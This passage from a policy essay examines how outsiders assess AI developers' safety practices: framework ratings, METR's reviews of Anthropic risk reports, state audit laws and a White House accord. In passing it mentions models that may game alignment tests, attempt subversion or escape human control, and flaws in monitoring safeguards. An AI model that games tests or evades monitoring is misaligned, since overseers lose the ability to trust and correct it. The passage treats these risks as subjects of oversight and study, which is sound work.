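Attributing a claim to the company, as the November entries do, is a simple and useful precaution, but the attribution disappears once reviewers turn the evidence into a letter grade. A reader who sees Anthropic's B- for safety frameworks can't tell how much of the grade is based on Anthropic's own claims.

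### Grading what companies have promised

The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks and warned that implementation "can be mixed". Raters can avoid having to assess implementation by grading only the framework documents.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve developers from public information in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. The March 2026 version uses 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them and who is in charge.

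The researchers scored every criterion from 0% to 100%. A criterion that the framework doesn't mention gets 0%, a bare acknowledgement gets 10%, and partial treatment with few details gets 25%. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". After the first round of scoring, two more researchers checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

An earlier edition drew on everything the companies published. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the evidence to the frameworks because some developers publish far more than others and a research paper may describe an experiment that the company has since abandoned, whereas a framework is at least a commitment still in force.

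Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best available passage for every criterion would score 51%. Scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding, and the researchers call it aspirational. Anthropic's score is out of date because it applies to a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

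These scores measure written commitments, not conduct. Seven of the twelve companies got 0% for involving internal auditors because their frameworks don't mention any, but a large company may well have an internal audit department that its AI framework leaves out. The scale's higher grades can obscure this because they refer to implementation that "appears complete", although the researchers read only the frameworks.

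Ratings based on public documents can also be too generous. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, and that promise can earn points even though xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report those results. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate companies with detailed commitments and poor follow-through, and underrate those with good practice and sparse documents. They also check whether a framework includes a process, not whether the process is good, so a danger threshold set far too high can score well.

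Reading documents closely is a good way to notice when a promise gets weaker. For example, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version lacked. Anyone could see this by comparing the two texts, without help from xAI.

### What a zero means

The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen companies in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each company had kept them.

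They used only information that the companies had released by the end of 2024. They read the main documents and used an AI search tool to find more. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. The two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the scores. This is only moderately reassuring because the indicators were yes-or-no questions, and two people answering by coin toss would agree about half the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments, such as "protecting children".

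OpenAI scored 83%, Apple scored 13%, and the average was 52%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two, and no company met all three.

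The conference version of the study by Wang and colleagues repeats the 17% average in its summary but gives 22.9% in its results section. The lower figure must be closer to the truth, because with eleven companies scoring zero and five meeting at most two indicators each, the average can't exceed 21%.

The study gives a company a zero if the search found no relevant document or if the documents it found weren't sufficient. A company with excellent weight security that it never describes could therefore get the same zero as a company that leaves its weights unprotected. Wang and colleagues point out that most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and that security concerns may keep them from doing so. Companies rarely document weight security in public even when they have it, so the lack of a document is only weak evidence that the protection is missing.

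Some zeros may also mean little because the commitment wasn't relevant to the company. Wang and colleagues note that the commitment on weights made little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models. Yet companies that produce no audio or images got full marks for watermarking, on the grounds that the commitment didn't apply to them. Irrelevance could therefore raise or lower a company's score, depending on the commitment.

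The average of 17% is much more informative about disclosure. More than a year after most of the companies publicly promised to protect their weights, outsiders could confirm very little of that protection. Wang and colleagues argue that companies could reveal more without weakening their security, because at least one company had met each indicator. This is persuasive for basic facts. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme for insider risks, which is of little use to a thief without details of how the programme works.

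A positive score also has a weakness, because it comes from the company's documents. The researchers did reject some claims. Meta counted its public releases as information sharing, for example, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond public disclosure. However, they gave points for steps in the right direction even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children for partnering with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

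A scorecard Guidelight published in August 2026 grades practices from "not implemented" to "full implementation", with the caveat that developers may have practices they haven't disclosed. Anyone who sees "not implemented" without that caveat could easily conclude that a developer lacks a safeguard when it just hasn't disclosed one.

### One release gate under three methods

None of these ratings tested a release gate like the fictional developer's. The table shows how each method would probably treat one.

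| The developer's gate | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described in public and followed | High score if the framework describes it well | 1 | Credit, as reviewers see fit |
| Described in public and ignored | The same high score | 1 | The same credit, unless a journalist or whistleblower exposes it |
| Followed but never described in public | 0% | 0 | Credit only if the developer mentions it in the survey |
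| Nonexistent, and the developer is silent | 0% | 0 | No credit |

The first two methods separate developers that publish from developers that don't. A hospital choosing a model would much rather know which developers follow their rules, but these methods can't distinguish the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth. The index can do slightly better because it also uses journalism and survey answers. But whether journalists expose a broken rule depends on luck, and survey answers are also just developers' assertions.

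### The case for rating from outside

Even so, a developer can't prevent these ratings by refusing access. The index graded xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral although none of them answered its survey. A better-informed assessor who needed their permission might have had nothing to publish. The raters also don't have to soften their findings to secure future access.

Raters who use public information can apply the same questions to many companies at about the same time. An inside investigation usually concerns one company and one set of problems, so its findings are hard to compare with those from other companies. Comparison also shows what is feasible, because if one developer has promised outside audits, its competitors will find it harder to argue that such a promise is impractical.

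However, companies' scores can be compared only within a single rating. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Both can be right, because Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while the index also counts research, governance and model behaviour.

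Readers can check much of the work. Wang and colleagues released a justification and sources for all 480 scores, and Stelling and colleagues published more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions. A developer that disagrees can point to a passage the researchers missed. When a review relies on internal documents, the public usually can't see them and has to trust the reviewer's reading.

The ratings also reward disclosure, which is part of their purpose. The Future of Life Institute wants to make safety practices visible and comparable so that companies' reputations depend on them. Five companies took part in the survey for its December 2025 edition, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called this "a win for transparency". Companies that don't respond can now attract attention too. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities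 grow* (Axios, 2026) named the four that hadn't answered the latest survey.

Disclosure is valuable even before anyone verifies it, because people can challenge a specific public claim if it is false. If the fictional developer announces that its officer signed all 400 updates and held back three, an employee who knows of an unsigned one can contradict it. A statement that the company "takes release decisions seriously" is too vague to disprove.

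Companies may learn to write their policies for the rating. A policy team can add a paragraph about internal audit in an afternoon, much faster than the company can set up the audit, and a rating based on documents gives the same points for either. Legal liability discourages empty promises. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for a violation of their own frameworks, so a promise made only to gain points could become expensive. But the risk of a fine might also persuade a cautious company to promise less.

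Raters could reduce the problem by giving more credit for reports of what a company did than for descriptions of what it intends. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and suggest that companies report on their actions after six months. For a release gate, such a report could include the number of updates, the number of sign-offs and the number of releases the officer refused.

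## Reviews that use non-public evidence

Some assessors see internal material as well as public documents, and can compare a company's public statements with its private ones.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report, one of its regular assessments of the dangers of its models. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubled pace of progress is a threshold in its safety policy. METR could also read the private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less certain. The central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told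 readers more.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Although the public wording fitted the central estimate, a reader could easily have concluded that the threshold was still some way off.

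### Checked, or taken on trust

Internal material often consists of further statements by the company. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR reported that the answers made it more confident in its test results. Those answers work much like the written representations a company gives its auditor. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts. METR still had to assume that the company had answered many questions in good faith, and warned that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

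A review is therefore most useful if it explains how the reviewer learned each fact. The table shows four ways an assessor with internal access might describe the basis for a conclusion about the fictional developer's release gate.

| The assessor's description | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| "We exported the release log and compared all 400 sign-off and go-live times." | The assessor checked the gate directly. |
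| "The developer gave us 20 sign-off forms that it had chosen." | The gate worked at least 20 times, if the forms are genuine. |
| "The developer summarised its own check of the gate for us." | The developer says that it checked. |
| "The officer told us that every update is signed." | The gate is still an asserted practice. |

All four assessors could truthfully write that they had "reviewed non-public information about the release gate".

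### Anthropic's rules for external review

The latest version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in July 2026. It commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months and sets out when outsiders must review one. Anthropic calls these reviews an experiment.

A review is compulsory only if the report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation.

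A report is significantly redacted if people who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with the report. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, its chief executive, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (which helps choose its directors) can each decide that a report meets this definition. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and could object if they thought the public version left out too much.

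Requiring both conditions makes some sense, since outsiders can judge a complete public report for themselves. But Anthropic decides whether the first condition applies, and it revised its definition of the threshold in both April and July 2026. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

It is now unclear whether the first condition applies. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 stock-market filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, the company had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The policy's definition of the threshold includes a doubling that the company expects, but its rule on external review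 applies to reports that cover models which cross the threshold. Anthropic could argue from this text that a report on today's models needs no review, and a critic could argue that it does.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request a review even when the two conditions aren't met. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not used this power for the August report.

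Anthropic selects the reviewers, but must consult its board and get the trust's approval. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including how such tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, and the policy bars reviewers who have financial interests in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff.

The reviewers receive the risk report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic may remove from their copy only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, which is much less than it may remove from the public version. It can divide the report among several reviewers as long as every section goes to at least one of them. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

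These rules give reviewers the report but not the records behind it. In the policy, Anthropic says only that it expects to spend "some time" answering follow-up questions. If the fictional developer adopted the same rules, a reviewer could read the report's full description of the release gate without seeing a sign-off form. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* finds the risk reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

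The written review must cover four subjects:

- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks
- how strong its reasoning and analysis are
- which key claims the reviewer disagrees with, and why
- how the company could reduce the risks further

The reviewer must also assess the redactions without revealing what they hide. This includes whether Anthropic's stated reasons are convincing, whether the redactions balance its interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of them matter to the reviewer's disagreements. The last assessment is especially useful because readers can learn from it whether the missing passages are part of the dispute. Reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

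A separate rule requires Anthropic to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This is closer to a test of operating effectiveness. It could show whether the responsible officer approved decisions as promised, but it won't assess whether those decisions were good. The policy doesn't mention publishing the results.

In practice, reviewers' rights vary. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. METR, in the top tier, can publish without approval and publicly question redactions, although customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Its review would therefore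 not meet the policy's requirements for compulsory external review.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because a bank can't choose its supervisor.

### METR's review of the February 2026 report

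METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, finished in April 2026, shows what an assessor can do with a moderate amount of internal material. It examines one claim, that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

Anthropic's argument had two steps. First, Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so it couldn't automate AI research. Second, AI research was the field Anthropic understood best and an early proxy for other fields, so automation in those fields was also unlikely. Most tests of how well models work on their own had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the first step relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees.

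METR used the public report, the model's system card and its own earlier measurements of Claude models. Anthropic also gave METR a private document containing an internal critique of the report, some results of its monitoring for faster progress, and the survey questions. METR also drew on what it had learned in a previous review, including answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR divided the argument into five claims and judged the reasoning and the information separately from whether it agreed. A "significant" issue creates real doubt about a claim but doesn't overturn the report's conclusion. A "critical" issue would overturn the conclusion, and METR found none.

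| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields and isn't very close to it | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
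| It would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident in the first claim, its reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |

METR accepted the first claim and the third but wasn't sure that one followed from the other. AI could speed up progress enormously without automating everything, for example if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR also wanted an argument that AI research would be automated before dangerous research in other fields. It thought this was likely but had not investigated it deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

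Its criticism of the survey was more damaging. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was zero, so even 16 such answers couldn't establish that the risk was very low.

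Five of the 16 employees initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no particular reason to suspect pressure, but noted that it "only received summaries" of these conversations. It called the follow-up a minor issue. That seems lenient, because Anthropic chose people whose answers implied more risk, so following up with them could hardly have made the overall result more alarming.

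The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. It opened by saying the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model needed a higher safety level, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that employees could judge such questions accurately at all, based on its own experiments on programmers' productivity. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%".

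METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests hadn't shown the necessary abilities, and people had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

Much of that outside evidence appeared after the model's release. It supports the view that releasing Opus 4.6 was safe, but not that Anthropic had good enough grounds for thinking so at the time.

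METR gave Anthropic two versions of the review on April 27. The original covered the report as it stood, while the updated version allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. The corrections removed two issues:

- **A missing answer (significant).** Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five employees it contacted had never directly answered the question.
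- **A missing word (minor).** The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software, and the report left out "modest", which slightly overstated the result.

Anthropic told METR about the missing answer, which someone with only the public documents couldn't have discovered. The survey's weaknesses remained in both versions because rewording the report could not fix them.

The updated version gives credit for changes that Anthropic hadn't yet made. METR recommends that readers use the original, and promised another update if the actual corrections differed materially.

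Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. It made no redactions, and METR could have disclosed any. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it had never appeared.

### The Frontier Risk Report and its redaction statement

For the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time, using its access to their internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. It then wrote a private report for each company and a single public report. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

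The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response to their comments.

Any company could also leave without the public finding out, until it approved the first disclosure. METR lists this as one reason the pilot didn't provide robust accountability. If companies with embarrassing results are the most likely to leave, the published results will make the industry look better than it is. Readers know that four companies stayed, but would not have known if a fifth had left. A silent exit also keeps readers from drawing the negative conclusions they might draw from a public refusal.

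In a redaction summary statement near the top of the report, METR says that the companies removed nothing "important to our conclusions", except where the report notes otherwise. If they had, METR would have issued a "qualified" statement. Unlike an auditor's scope limitation, this qualification concerns evidence that METR saw but the public can't, so a redaction reduces what readers can check without making METR less sure.

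METR itself decides which redactions are important. It acknowledges that companies removed some interesting details supporting its key claims, and that these removals did not lead it to qualify its statement. It also left out some unflattering remarks that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but an unqualified statement doesn't mean that the published evidence is complete.

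Six months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided a clear example of a qualified statement. It opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

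ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the response of Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a serious reason to redact them, because publishing them would increase the risk METR was studying. But the redactions also limit outside review more than usual. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

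The table compares the terms of these reviews with those that thezvi quotes for Apollo Research's work at OpenAI.

| Review | The company's rights | What the assessor may disclose about redactions | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's February 2026 report | Redact or veto | That they exist | None |
| Frontier Risk Report | Redact or anonymise its own information, or leave silently | Any that METR considers important | None important, except where noted |
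| METR on the pace of Anthropic's research | Redact non-public information | That they exist, and whether findings depend on them | Most of the key evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How they affect the conclusions | Not yet known |

### Access, evidence and action

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how outside evaluators' access to AI companies can produce useful results. Access is easy to mistake for evidence because companies can announce it the day they grant it, while findings take months.

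Access lets an assessor test a claim, but the assessor gets evidence only from a test that the claim could have failed. An assessor could spend four months at the fictional developer, with a company laptop and a desk beside the officer, and would still know little about the gate without comparing sign-off times with go-live times. Another assessor who never entered the building could find three unsigned updates in an afternoon, using a direct export of both sets of times.

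Evidence that convinces an assessor may never be published. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. An outside expert who reads only "we saw the data and are satisfied" can't correct a mistake in the analysis or learn how to improve the next one.

Even published evidence may not lead to a fix. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers 449 reports on leading AI models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Of the 1,120 findings, the researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no public account from a company that credited the finding and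 described a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of findings without a documented response, because a company that fixed a fault quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. The 25 documented responses are the companies' own accounts, and the study's criteria don't require anyone to have confirmed that the fixes worked. After METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems in summer 2026, OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two evaluators had not verified the fixes.

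Governments rarely acted on the adverse findings. The Belfer Center found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211, and only one case involved binding action. Its researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing faults and verifying the repairs, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and finance. To verify a repair to a release gate, for example, the assessor could return after 90 days and try again to push an unsigned update through.

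### Why reviewers write opinions

None of these reviews gives a company an overall grade, partly because assessors have little to grade against. Cotra points out that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. For example, a company may report good results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught its models to game the tests.

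The assessors also had their own reasons not to give grades. METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies in its Frontier Risk Report, and grades would have encouraged them.

A written opinion can express a mixed result accurately. METR thought the February report's conclusion was right but the case for it was inadequate. A single grade based on either the conclusion or the argument would have misled some readers. A written opinion can also describe faults that nobody thought to include in a scoring scheme, such as a survey whose lowest option was "below 50%".

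However, opinions are harder to use. A hospital can't write "METR broadly agrees" into a contract, and few buyers will read 13 pages about a survey. A company can truthfully quote the agreement and omit the criticism. Readers also can't easily compare two companies, or the same company in February and August, if the reviews cover different claims.

METR marks claims separately, which avoids some of these problems because it shows where the argument is weak without reducing it to one number. But "significant issue" is METR's own category, and another assessor might have called the survey's faults critical.

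Reviews would be easier to compare if their claims were set in advance. According to thezvi, Apollo will assess four claims at OpenAI, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. One well-documented attempt would disprove that claim, and another assessor could test it at a different company. Another claim, that "strong evaluations" do not elicit subversion, will be harder to compare until assessors agree on what counts as strong.

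## Who requires the check and who pays for it

METR and Apollo Research can review AI developers because the developers invited them. Anthropic wrote the rules for external review of its own risk reports and can change those rules. Governments have started to add requirements, but most of these require developers to publish documents without requiring an outside check. Illinois will be the first US state to require a yearly audit, starting in 2028, and the developer will choose and pay the auditor.

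### What the laws require

California acted first. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law, signed in September 2025, requires developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's template, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as closely resembling both laws.

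The main duties in all three states fall on developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws concern catastrophic risks, such as an incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A developer's framework could therefore comply without covering bad medical advice to individual patients.

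| Rules | What developers must publish | What they must keep | Outside assessment | Standard of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** (since January 2026) | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Anything they redact from these documents, for five years | Not required, but developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part | None |
| **New York, RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | The same | The same | The same | None |
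| **Illinois, SB 315** (framework and audit from January 2028) | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit report | The same, plus the full audit report until five years after the model is withdrawn | A yearly audit of compliance | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| **EU AI Act and Code of Practice** | Under the Code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to limit risks | Technical documentation and, under the Code, a record of key risk decisions | Under the Code, outside tests of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Detailed for tests of models, thin for company procedures |

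The state laws require a large developer to publish its framework and to "implement" and "comply with" it, so a promise in the framework becomes a legal duty. If the fictional developer's framework promised a signature for each of its 400 updates, one unsigned update would break the law.

Like the other two laws, the New York State Senate (2026) bill that amended the RAISE Act bans materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban should discourage a developer from claiming a release gate it doesn't have but, like a written representation, does little about sincere mistakes.

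Developers still write their own frameworks. They must describe how they review test results and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but the states don't require a signature or a minimum set of tests. Developers also explain how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new public report. The fictional developer could class 396 of its updates as minor.

The European rules give regulators more information than they give the public. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and document the work. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office. They also have outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified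 evaluators. The Code doesn't require these evaluators to check whether the company's staff follow its framework. The Act allows the European Commission to evaluate models itself and appoint independent experts.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the reasoning behind California's law. Companies know the most about the technology, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, which government bodies then verify. The law currently relies much more on trust in companies than on verification, and the report acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

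New York's original AI safety bill would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The state's financial regulator may still consider additional reporting or publication requirements.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the developer to give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking, but it may not withhold them for security reasons.

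The audit report must cover whether the developer has "substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them. It must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the responsible senior staff have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, and the auditor describes the methods and the kind of information reviewed. A reader should therefore be able to tell whether the auditor exported the release log or interviewed the officer, unless the developer redacts that part.

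The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security or public safety, and must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns permit. The state might see little more than the public does, because the Act gives the attorney general and the emergency management agency access to the report "with redactions".

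The Act's weakest part is its standard of evidence. "Generally accepted auditing standards" are the accounting profession's rules for auditing company accounts, and they call for reasonable assurance. Illinois may have meant to require that level, but the Act doesn't mention levels of assurance, sample sizes or the period an auditor must test. One auditor could check all 400 sign-offs and another only ten, and both could report substantial compliance.

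CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology industry group, objected before the bill passed that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

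Linero's criticism is weaker for specific promises, where the framework itself provides the criterion. But relying on the framework also limits what the audit can achieve. A developer that exactly follows a modest framework would pass, while one with an ambitious framework and a few lapses would have deviations to explain. The law could therefore reward developers for making cautious promises.

The penalties may be too small to change that calculation. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a first fine might cost no more than a moderately thorough audit.

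### When the law requires a record

When sign-off records are optional, a missing one may only mean that the developer keeps poor records. A legal duty to keep them makes a missing record a breach, which an assessor can report without deciding whether the control exists. It also makes the missing record stronger evidence that the control doesn't exist, because a developer with a working control then has a good reason to keep proof of it.

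In the earlier example, only 40% of real controls had documents, so finding no documents lowered the probability that the control existed only from 0.6 to 0.5. If a law raised that share to 98% and nothing else changed, finding none would lower it to about 0.03.

A legal duty can also make records less convincing, because developers without the control may start filling in forms to satisfy the law. Assessors would then have to shift time from checking whether forms exist to comparing them with server logs.

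The state laws create this effect for very few records. They require developers to keep the passages they cut from public documents, which rarely include a sign-off form. The EU's Code comes closer, since signatories must keep track of key decisions in assessing and reducing risk, and a major release is surely one. A state could get a similar result through the framework. If the fictional developer promised there to keep every signature for five years, a missing signature would breach the promise and therefore the law. But the developer doesn't have to promise that, and if its records are poor, it is safest leaving the subject out.

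### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The accord is one page long and voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

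The companies agreed to four layers of checks. They will monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, and an internal team will make sure that the monitoring works. They will also engage "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same thing (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

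This arrangement is sensible in principle and resembles the way companies oversee their accounts. The external assessment explicitly covers whether controls are "operating as intended". Most current ratings can't establish this operating effectiveness.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

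- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet its own deadline by hiring an auditor on New Year's Eve and still have no findings a year later.

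The order of the dates is also awkward. The auditor arrives a month before the standards are due, so the two sides may have to agree on the scope before anyone knows what the controls should achieve. The board committee may then review compliance before the auditor has tested anything. If an assessor applied HITRUST's rule that a new control must run for 90 days before testing, controls started on January 31 could not be tested until May.

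Even the auditor's job is unclear. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement in which companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a company's models is a different task from testing whether its controls work.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. It also leaves open who qualifies as independent and whether anyone outside the company will read the results. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has suggested that auditors could report to boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as promising that the government won't "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they’ve done their work". There is no procedure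 for this yet.

The accord is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only one that requires independent audits.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Under both the accord and the Illinois law, developers pick and pay the people who check them. The best evidence on how this affects audits comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India.

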